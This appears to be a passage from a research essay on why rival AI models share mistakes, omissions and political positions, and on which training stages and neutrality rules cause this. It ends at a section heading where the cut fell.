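When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average across 71 models and 14,042 questions, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models from the same company shared more mistakes than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the first test and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more mistakes,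 even across companies. Using models from different companies therefore reduces shared mistakes a little, but not enough to make the mistakes of two leading models independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure called CAPA. It asks how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

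CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right 81% of the time and both would pick the same wrong option 0.3% of the time, so they would agree 81.3% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

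Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate. When a study uses one model to grade others, as many studies of political bias do, a high grade could therefore reflect similarity to the judge rather than quality.

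### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Both studies compare models with a hypothetical pair for which every question is equally difficult. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that this can make errors appear correlated. Suppose every model gets the easy half of the questions right and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the others right. Two models will both be wrong on 12.5% of the questions, twice the 6.25% that their overall accuracy of 75% would predict. Their error correlation will be 0.33, even though among questions of the same difficulty, one model's errors don't help predict the other's.

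When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty, the correlations on the same two tests shrank a lot, and some became slightly negative. But researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the similarity among those models almost disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They concluded that the smaller test, which has mostly well-known commercial models, can't settle whether there is a monoculture. The larger one does show some monoculture, because models still clustered by family and developer in ways that neither accuracy nor subject explained.

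Whether to adjust for question difficulty depends on what an assessor wants to know. An assessor who wants to find out whether companies' methods are making models alike should adjust for it. Someone deciding whether to trust three matching answers should not, because three wrong answers are equally misleading whether the models share a blind spot or the question is hard.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) gives the main evidence against the bleakest view, which is that all models behave as one. It tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt, and found that people rarely got a bad result from every model. The models still behaved similarly, but changing the prompt produced some variety even in a single model's results.

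Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently. The strict cutoff contributed to this result, because how often people are rejected everywhere depends on how selective the firms are as well as on how similar the models are.

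### Current models

The models in those studies are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in recent ones. The study gave models pairs of answers and asked which was better. The results below are for the same 400 pairs.

| Group | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
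| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three rival companies, but together they provided only about as much independent evidence as 1.4 models. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlations among the leading models, which suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain them. But Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well the small models did, and different questions may be hard for the leading models.

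Shared mistakes can also make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model on specialist questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Asking several models can still work much better than asking one model repeatedly. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had a Qwen model produce 12 answers to each of 30 competition maths problems. The most common answer was right on 11 problems. Liu also had four models from different developers solve each problem once, and used their agreement to choose among Qwen's answers. The chosen answer was right on 17 problems.

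The advantage was much smaller on graduate-level science questions, at 35.9% against 33.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question, all the models gave the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time, whereas this never happened on the 30 maths problems. There are many ways to get a calculation wrong, so two matching answers are strong evidence that the answer is right. But models that share a common misconception can agree on a wrong answer.

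### Facts that models leave out

Tests with an answer key can't detect omissions. If every assistant describes a war accurately but leaves out the same massacre, none of them has made a factual error.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the range of facts that models mention. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics. The models answered each request once from memory and once with web pages to draw on. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and software grouped claims together if each implied the other. Under this strict rule, "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" count as different claims, because the first doesn't imply the second.

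The researchers calculated the entropy-based effective number of claims for each model and topic. A model that keeps producing rare claims needs a larger sample before most of them appear, so the researchers compared samples that covered about the same estimated share of what each source could produce.

Newer models generally made a wider range of claims than older ones, with Qwen as the exception. GPT-5 had the widest range, with an average effective number of 2,621 claims, but the first 40 Google results for each topic reached 3,110, or 18.7% more. The real gap is probably larger, because the search results covered less of what was available. Letting models draw on web pages increased their range considerably. Larger models had a narrower range than smaller ones.

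The method counts false claims as well as true ones, so a wider range of claims isn't always better. Small models may score well partly because they make more things up. Few people read 40 web pages or write 200 requests, so the figures describe what a whole population might see, not what one user learns.

Wright and colleagues also scored each model separately, so their scores don't show whether a second model would supply the facts that the first one omitted. Their comparison with Wikipedia gives some evidence that it often wouldn't. Across the models, answers about five of eight countries reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one, and the reverse was true for none of the eight. The requests were in English, so a user who asked in another language might get different facts.

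### Is a different model better than a good one?

A second model that makes different mistakes may also make more of them. Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known argument that the difference can be worth the extra mistakes in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated agents searching for the highest value on a ring of random numbers. Each agent had its own rule for which positions to check, and when one got stuck, the next continued from there. Randomly chosen groups tended to beat groups of the best individual agents, because the best agents used similar rules and got stuck in the same places.

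The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem behind the simulation is nearly trivial, because it assumes that whenever the search is stuck short of the best answer, some agent in the pool can find a better one. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that the simulation's result depends on the problem. When they replaced the random numbers with smoother landscapes, where skill on one problem carries over to the next, groups of the best agents could win.

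For someone consulting assistants, the more important assumption is that every agent recognises a better answer when it finds one. Programmers can often tell which answer is better by running the code, but a person with two conflicting accounts of a recession usually can't. In the Colombian test, voting often failed to pick out the correct answer, even though at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

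Hossain and colleagues' results support both sides. Adding the five weak models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number and raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a group of only GPT, Claude and Grok did better. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed group did best, scoring 71.3% to the three-model group's 68.0%. Diversity seems to help most when even the best models are unreliable.

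### Checking whether a second model adds information

An assessor should start with questions like the ones users ask, and an answer key that doesn't come from models. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that labelled pupils' difficulties in maths tutoring agreed with one another considerably more than with the human consensus.

The next step is to count how often the second model's answers reveal the first one's mistakes. Suppose two models each get 40 of 200 questions wrong. They are both wrong on 24 questions and give the same wrong answer on 18 of them. They therefore agree on 162 questions, the 144 that both got right and these 18. When they agree, they are right 144 / 162, or 89%, of the time, compared with 80% for either model alone. If their errors had been independent, with three equally likely wrong answers to each question, the figure would have been about 98%.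 The second model gives a different answer on 22 of the first one's 40 mistakes, so a user who checked every disagreement against another source would still miss the other 18.

The assessor should then ask the first model again and repeat the count. If the model's second attempt exposes 20 of the 40 mistakes, the rival adds very little.

To test for omissions, an assessor needs a checklist of facts from sources other than models. For car-free streets, the assessor could collect facts from traffic studies, shopkeepers, disability groups and the ambulance service, then count how many the second model mentions that the first left out. The assessor should again compare this with how many a repeat answer from the first model adds. The repeat answer and the second model's answer should be equally long, since a longer one will usually include more facts.

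The check can make a second model look more useful than it is if the questions are mostly calculations, where two models' wrong answers rarely match. It can also miss the mistakes that matter most for lock-in, because people who share a false belief with the models will write it into the answer key.

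## How training makes rival models alike

A company that wants its assistant to avoid its rivals' mistakes and favourite answers needs to know which stages of training produce them, because some stages cost far more to change than others.

A stage of training makes rival models alike only if it pushes them towards the same answers. Training can also make one company's model always compare time to a river and another's always compare it to a thief. Each model would be repetitive, but their answers would differ. Most experiments on training measure how much a single model repeats itself, so they are only indirect evidence of how similar different models are.

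### Overlapping pretraining text

Pretraining teaches a model to give each possible next word the probability it has in the training text. Suppose "time is a" is followed by "river" 30% of the time and "thief" 20% of the time in a collection of text. Any model that learned this text perfectly would give those same probabilities, whoever built it.

Qiao and colleagues proved more generally that two models will behave alike, whatever their internal design, if both fit their training data closely, the two datasets are similar, and the data cover the kinds of questions users ask. They offer the theorem as a possible explanation for the convergence they measured, not as evidence that shared data caused it. The leading companies don't publish their pretraining text, so outsiders can't measure how much of it overlaps.

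Overlap would explain why rival models rank the same answers highly, but not why they give the top one so often. A perfect predictor in the example above would output "river" only 30% of the time.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for when in training this concentration begins. They used two sets of models whose developers publish a copy after each stage: OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from scratch, and Tülu 3, which the institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked each copy the 100 open-ended questions from the hivemind study, repeating each question 50 times. After instruction tuning, a model's answers to the same question already had an average similarity above 0.7 for most questions, and the later stages raised the averages only a little. The questions with the most uniform answers were nearly the same after instruction tuning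 as at the end of training.

Either instruction tuning creates the repetition or it reveals preferences that the model acquired in pretraining. To find out which, Fortier and colleagues instruction-tuned a Llama base model with 8 billion parameters. They used 950 general examples, none of which involved writing a metaphor, and 30 that showed the format "[topic] is a [something]". None of the 30 covered the five test topics or used the comparisons the researchers expected to see. The tuned model still had a clear favourite comparison for four of the five topics, including a river for time, and it can't have learned those favourites from the tuning examples.

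They then added one metaphor for each topic and retrained the model. The effect depended on how often the model already used that metaphor. When they added its most common metaphor, it made up between 48% and 92% of the new answers, depending on the topic. When they added its sixth most common, that metaphor made up only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt comparisons to food, such as time as a sandwich, and still called time a river in 48% of its answers about time.

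Instruction tuning can introduce a preference as well as amplify one. In experiments by Fortier and colleagues, the model learned an implausible metaphor for time once the data contained five to seven copies of it, although they conclude that tuning can only amplify existing preferences. That is a lot of copies for a set of fewer than 1,000 examples, each of which the model could see up to 15 times. Commercial developers use far larger sets, and nobody knows whether the number of copies or their share of the data matters more.

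### Base models that already have favourites

If the favourites come from pretraining, a base model should show them before any instruction tuning. When Fortier and colleagues gave base models only the start of a sentence about time, the models continued it in many ways, with comparisons that ranged from a rubber band to a worm. Adding the words "Sure! Happy to help." in front made the answers much more uniform. With that opening, the favourites of three base models from different developers were:

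| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |

This comparison is more direct evidence about rivals because different organisations pretrained the models. All three models shared a favourite on two topics and used closely related images for hope, but they differed on nostalgia. Pretraining seems to give each model favourites, which rivals often but not always share. The One-Word Census also suggests that favourites begin in pretraining, since base models already tended to favour the answers that finished assistants give.

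Text written by chatbots may be part of the cause, along with human writing. The web now contains a great deal of it, and an opening like "Sure! Happy to help." could lead a base model to imitate it. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other two models before its answers converged, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have seen more assistant-style text in pretraining. If so, some of the similarity that seems to come from shared human culture actually comes from earlier assistants.

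In a preliminary analysis of pretraining text, Fortier and colleagues found that how often a comparison appears does not by itself predict whether a model will favour it. Their experiments covered only metaphors on five topics. They make a good case that models have these favourites before post-training, but they don't show what causes them.

### Why preference optimisation favours one answer

Preference optimisation usually has two aims. It raises the answers' predicted ratings, called rewards. It also keeps the model close to its earlier self, so that it doesn't drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the answer probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move apart. Training then maximises

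average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets how heavily drift counts against the model. It might seem that this penalty would preserve variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain why it often doesn't. For any two answers a and b, the model that best meets both aims has

P_new(a) / P_new(b) = [P_old(a) / P_old(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

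where P_old and P_new are an answer's probabilities before and after training, and R is its reward. Because the reward gap is inside an exponential, a small gap can produce a huge difference in probability.

Suppose a model recommends a broad expansion of the car-free streets half the time and an expansion with exemptions the other half. Raters would be happy with either answer but slightly prefer the broad plan, which earns 0.1 more reward. If β is 0.05, the odds in favor of the broad plan become exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, and the model recommends it 88% of the time. If β is 0.01, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and the model almost never recommends exemptions.

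When two answers earn the same reward, this kind of training doesn't change their relative probabilities. If a model favored one over the other 80 to 20 before training, it still does afterward, however small β is. The training therefore can't restore an equally good answer that pretraining made rare.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximising average reward, and lists a strong KL penalty among the usual defences. The two accounts are compatible, since the formula also gives more varied answers when β is larger. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a weak penalty on eight very simple language models, with a reward that only distinguished valid answers from invalid ones. With β at 0.02, 99.6% of the models' answers were valid, but the models used very few of the valid answers available.

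Preference optimisation makes rival models more alike only if their rewards favour similar answers. Suppose two companies start with the 50–50 model, so that their recommendations match half the time. With β at 0.05, the two models will match 79% of the time if both companies' raters slightly prefer the broad plan, but only 21% of the time if the raters have opposite preferences. The training exaggerates whatever the raters favour, so it could make rivals less alike as easily as more alike. In practice, companies may want similar things from their raters, and shared leaderboards and AI judges can reinforce that similarity.

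### Where in post-training variety disappears

Researchers first blamed preference optimisation for the loss of variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained an early Llama model to summarise Reddit posts and tested existing Llama models that followed instructions. They compared 16 answers to each of 500 inputs. Models trained with preference optimisation gave much less varied answers to the same input than models with only instruction tuning, but performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input. Those models are now obsolete, and because the comparison began after instruction tuning, it couldn't show how much variety that stage had already removed.

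Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started from the base model instead. They followed the smaller OLMo 3, which has 7 billion parameters, through three kinds of post-training. The "Think" version learned to reason before answering, the "Instruct" version answers directly, and the "RL-Zero" versions skipped instruction tuning and preference optimisation and went straight to reinforcement learning. This stage rewards answers that pass a check, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. They measured the average embedding distance between a model's answers to the same prompt, across 15 tasks. The middle columns show the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

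| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Which stage removes most of the variety therefore depends on the training recipe. The Think version's tuning examples came from only two other models, while the Instruct version's came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains why Think lost more at the first stage. But the developers built Instruct by retraining the Think model after its instruction tuning, so Instruct may have recovered some variety simply from the extra round of training. Both versions also ended with about the same amount of variety, so broader data may only delay the loss.

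Models lose some variety in training because they make fewer mistakes. On maths problems, Karouzos and colleagues estimate that 57% to 64% of the loss was instead a real narrowing among correct answers. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, while Think solved 93%. A company could hardly sell an assistant that much worse than its rivals.

Variety fell most on questions where several views are reasonable. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think version lost 78% of its variety. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, so they may have become more alike in topic and phrasing while keeping different positions. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether those contradictions reflected a range of views or confusion. The Instruct version's answers contradicted one another less, which is closer to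 a real loss of viewpoints.

Fortier and colleagues found that instruction tuning mostly reveals favourites a model already has, while Karouzos and colleagues found that the tuning data matter a lot. These findings can both be right because the studies tested changes of very different sizes. The first added single examples to a small set, while the second compared sets of more than two million examples, which are likely to produce larger differences between models.

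### Learning from a rival's model

A developer that needs two million good answers can't easily pay people to write them, so many developers train on synthetic data, which is text that a model produced. When that text comes from another developer's model, the new model can pick up the other model's habits and mistakes.

Some models are trained on rival models' answers, and open projects publish enough detail to show it. According to Karouzos and colleagues, OLMo 3's Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked examples by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. The Instruct version then learned from examples that included answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and a GPT model also judged some of the answer pairs used for preference optimisation. An American non-profit's assistant therefore learned from the models of three companies in two countries. In an earlier case, one of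 the Llama models that Kirk and colleagues tested had learned to follow instructions from answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

Commercial developers rarely publish this kind of detail, so the open projects can't show how common distillation is among the most popular assistants. They do show that an assistant's brand is a poor guide to where its answers came from. If ten start-ups trained their assistants on the output of one model, they would look like ten competitors, but an error in that model could reach the users of all ten.

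There is better evidence that distillation makes a model's answers less varied than that it makes them resemble its teacher's. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much OLMo's answers varied, but did not compare them with answers from QwQ or R1. The narrowing extended beyond reasoning problems to summaries, stories and contested topics. OLMo probably picked up some of its teachers' preferences too, but the study can't show which ones.

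### Do capable models converge on one picture of the world?

The causes described so far are, at least in principle, choices that developers make. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes a cause that no developer could avoid. A neural network turns each input into a vector, and these vectors form its internal representation of the world. The paper argues that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge, because all of them are modelling the same reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Text and images are like different shadows of one world, and a good enough model of either should recover that world.

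"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared language models with vision models, which learn from pictures, using captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, the vision model picked out the ten most similar images, and the language model picked out the ten most similar captions. The more the two lists overlapped, the more similarly the models organised the items. More capable language models agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were also more like one another.

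*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the image–caption test with far more images. One typical pair of models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in the original set of 1,024 images, but 0.8% in a set of 15 million. A small set may contain only one other photograph of a car, so both models match a car to it. In a large set, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

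Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a very strict test. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead, agreement stayed stable as the set grew. But on the strict test, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept much more of their agreement than language-vision pairs did. The trend had also weakened. Recent language models that do better on reasoning tests are at most as similar to vision models as the old trend would predict, and most are less similar. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise found clear agreement under a tolerant definition and almost none under the strictest ones. Models that learn from different kinds of data seem to share broad categories but agree less about finer details.

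Language models still organise details in very similar ways. Koepke and colleagues compared which items within a category six models from different families treated as most alike, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between the models. The models may agree because they all describe the same world or because they all learned from similar text. Comparing language models with one another can't separate these explanations, but comparing them with vision models helps a little, because vision models learn about the same world from different data. On the same measure, agreement between language and vision models was 77% to 85% as high as agreement between vision models. Much of the detailed agreement therefore seems possible without shared text. Shared text may explain some of the rest, but so may differences in the information that pictures and captions carry.

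Even complete convergence of this kind would not settle a political question. Every developer has a reason to build a model that knows where Paris is, but accurate knowledge of the world doesn't determine how the model should weigh a shopkeeper's income against a child's safety.

### Habits that training makes more distinct

Post-training also creates differences. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3 at each stage. This tests similarity between models more directly than counting how often each repeats itself. Many of the models' distinctive habits, including their opening and closing phrases and their use of headings, appeared during instruction tuning. By the end of training, the two differed even more in these habits but had become more alike in how heavily they used lists.

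The content of the two models' answers became more similar as training progressed. The embedding distance between their answers was 0.252 after instruction tuning, 0.172 after preference optimisation and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Sentence-by-sentence matching and shared phrases showed the same trend, so it isn't just a quirk of embeddings. Although preference optimisation made the models' content more similar, it also made their styles easier to tell apart.

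The comparison probably overstates how much post-training makes real competitors alike, because the Allen Institute for AI designed both recipes. A company with different raters and aims might have moved its model in another direction, as seems to have happened with Grok's politics.

### What a new competitor could escape

A new company has the most control over style. It can also choose its own raters, write its own principles and avoid training on rivals' answers, though the last would be expensive. Changing the reward can help preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues gave extra reward to good but rare answers and reported more diversity with no loss of quality.

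The similarity that comes from pretraining is much harder to avoid. A company that starts from another company's open-weight model inherits that model's preferences, and one that pays for its own pretraining will still probably use much of the same web text as its rivals. It could add archives, books or languages that its rivals neglect, but it would also take in text generated by their chatbots, which is hard to filter out reliably.

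This matters less for well-known political positions than for unfamiliar ideas. The web contains arguments for and against car-free streets, so a base model has already learned from both sides, and if Fortier and colleagues' results on metaphors also apply to viewpoints, a modest amount of tuning could get the model to express either one. A school of thought that barely appears in the pretraining text would need much more work, and the company would have to know about it. LeCun's Tapestry project, in which partners adapt one shared model, would face the same limit unless the partners also contributed different pretraining text.

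### Tracing a similarity to its cause

An assessor who finds that two assistants agree should ask both developers which base model they started from, which models supplied their training examples, and who or what rated the answers. If the developers publish versions of their models from each stage of training, the assessor can ask every version the same disputed questions and record its positions. If the two base models already favour the same position, changing the raters may not be enough to remove the agreement. If the agreement appears only after preference optimisation, the stage that uses the ratings, a competitor with different raters has a better chance of avoiding it.

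Base models can give misleading results because their answers depend so much on the prompt. When Fortier and colleagues replaced their example metaphors with ones about nature, the models' new metaphors shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. An assessor should therefore try several prompts and avoid examples that hint at a position. Developers' lists of teacher models can also be misleading, because two companies may name different teachers without knowing that both teachers learned from the same earlier model.

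## Evaluation norms and neutrality rules that favour similar answers

Two companies with different raters and teacher models may still build similar assistants if both aim to do well on the same tests. Some of these tests produce public rankings, and others measure political neutrality, which the US government now requires of the language models it buys.

### Leaderboards and AI judges

Some public leaderboards rank models by having people vote between two anonymous answers to the same question. Suppose 60% of voters prefer answers that set out both sides of a political question and 40% prefer a verdict. A model that always sets out both sides would then get 60% of the votes against one that always gives a verdict, so every developer who wants to rank highly has a reason to build the first kind, and the other 40% of voters have no effect on what gets built. In practice, this pressure is weaker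 because voters' tastes vary from question to question and developers care about more than rankings.

Developers often replace the voters with cheaper AI judges. There is only indirect evidence for the widespread worry that these judges reward the most common answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended questions, with 25 people judging each item. AI judges, and the smaller models that predict ratings during training, matched people less well on answers that people disagreed about, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A single score can't show how much people disagree, but it could favour an unusual answer as easily as a common one.

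Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. If a judge resembles the popular assistants, it will probably favour answers like theirs. A direct test would give judges a common answer and a rare one that people rate equally, and count how often they prefer each.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure neutrality

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the company's goal as "even-handedness", or treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The test sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, and another model grades the pair of answers. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. It also measured how often answers acknowledged the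 opposing view.

| Model | Even-handedness | Answers acknowledging the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Under 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Under 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

A model can therefore count as even-handed without showing a user both sides, as long as it writes an equally good one-sided essay for whoever asks. Many of the requests were for persuasive essays or arguments, which partly explains the low figures in the last column. The comparison between companies is also rough, because Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts but gave Claude one with instructions to be even-handed.

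OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades answers one at a time. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side when the user didn't ask for that, and refusing without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models scored worst on angry liberal questions.

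OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers could be higher. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), political and social topics came up in 5.75% of US Claude conversations in a sample week. If ChatGPT's share is similar, OpenAI's estimate allows for bias in up to about 1 in 575 political answers, which is still low.

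The two tests can miss different things. If an assistant tells a driver that cars should return to the centre and tells a cyclist, with equal enthusiasm, that cars should stay out, the pair of answers could do well on Anthropic's main score, while OpenAI's grader should penalise both for amplifying the user's view. But if users ask for one-sided essays and the model writes better ones for the left, a grader that scores one essay at a time may not detect the difference.

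Both companies nevertheless want much the same default answer. It gives no unsolicited political opinion, presents several perspectives where reasonable people disagree, and doesn't change with the user's apparent politics. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative, and wants the industry to adopt a shared standard for measuring bias. If two assistants fully met this goal of neutrality, users couldn't tell them apart by their politics.

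Models are already close to the top of Anthropic's scale. Three newer Claude models scored 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot is an automated news site, and it could not find how many prompt pairs or which grader produced the figure. At 99%, the test can hardly distinguish between good models, and any remaining political differences must lie in things it doesn't measure.

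The graders may also share a mistaken idea of neutrality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while people in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Agreement between AI graders is weak evidence that they are right when models tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

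### The US rules on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan models that don't favour "ideological dogmas". The order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Many American conservatives oppose DEI, and the order names no dogma from their own side.

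Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This exception could matter for pluralism because, on a natural reading, it would let a company sell the government an openly conservative or socialist model.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions. Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts at once and update their purchasing policies by March 2026. They must ask every supplier for its rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. For some uses they may also ask for system prompts, results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government, such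 as to meet China's content rules. The memo gives pairs of political prompts, the method Anthropic uses, as an example of a bias test. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

These rules are still in force, but agencies apply them with different strictness. The Pentagon told its purchasing staff in October 2026 that compliance is mandatory and gave them template contract language they can adapt. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, moved toward leniency, although its drafts first became stricter. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the March version asked for commercial efforts to comply, while the June version required compliance. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies then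 objected to parts of the draft, including the "unbiased AI principles".

The final clause mostly drops that phrase and the ban on partisan judgments. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October and that formal rulemaking is still to come. The clause doesn't cancel the budget office's memo, which expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

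None of this regulates what assistants say to the public. A supplier could probably satisfy an agency with a special system prompt and leave its public chatbot unchanged. Or it might find it cheaper to run one neutral model for everyone than two separate models, which is how Ball and Hackemann expect a large customer's rules to spread. Nobody has measured which is happening. The vague wording adds some pressure towards similarity, because a company that doesn't know what counts as ideological content is safest giving much the same answers as its rivals.

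### What users perceive as neutral

Anthropic and OpenAI leave most of the judging to models. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead had 10,007 Americans compare 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. The participants saw the answers side by side, without knowing which model wrote them, and made 180,126 judgments in total.

Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, so ordinary users can notice this similarity between rival companies' models.

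According to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), models given a short instruction to be neutral expressed more ambivalence, users found their answers more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. This gives developers a commercial reason to move towards neutrality as well as a political one.

But perceived slant is an awkward target, because a true statement can seem slanted to someone who dislikes its implications. A developer could therefore lower perceived slant by making accurate answers vaguer. Perceptions also depend on the reader's politics and the topic, which is why Westwood calls neutrality "a moving target" in the Hoover Institution's account of a March 2025 conference.

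### More sides in each answer, fewer across the market

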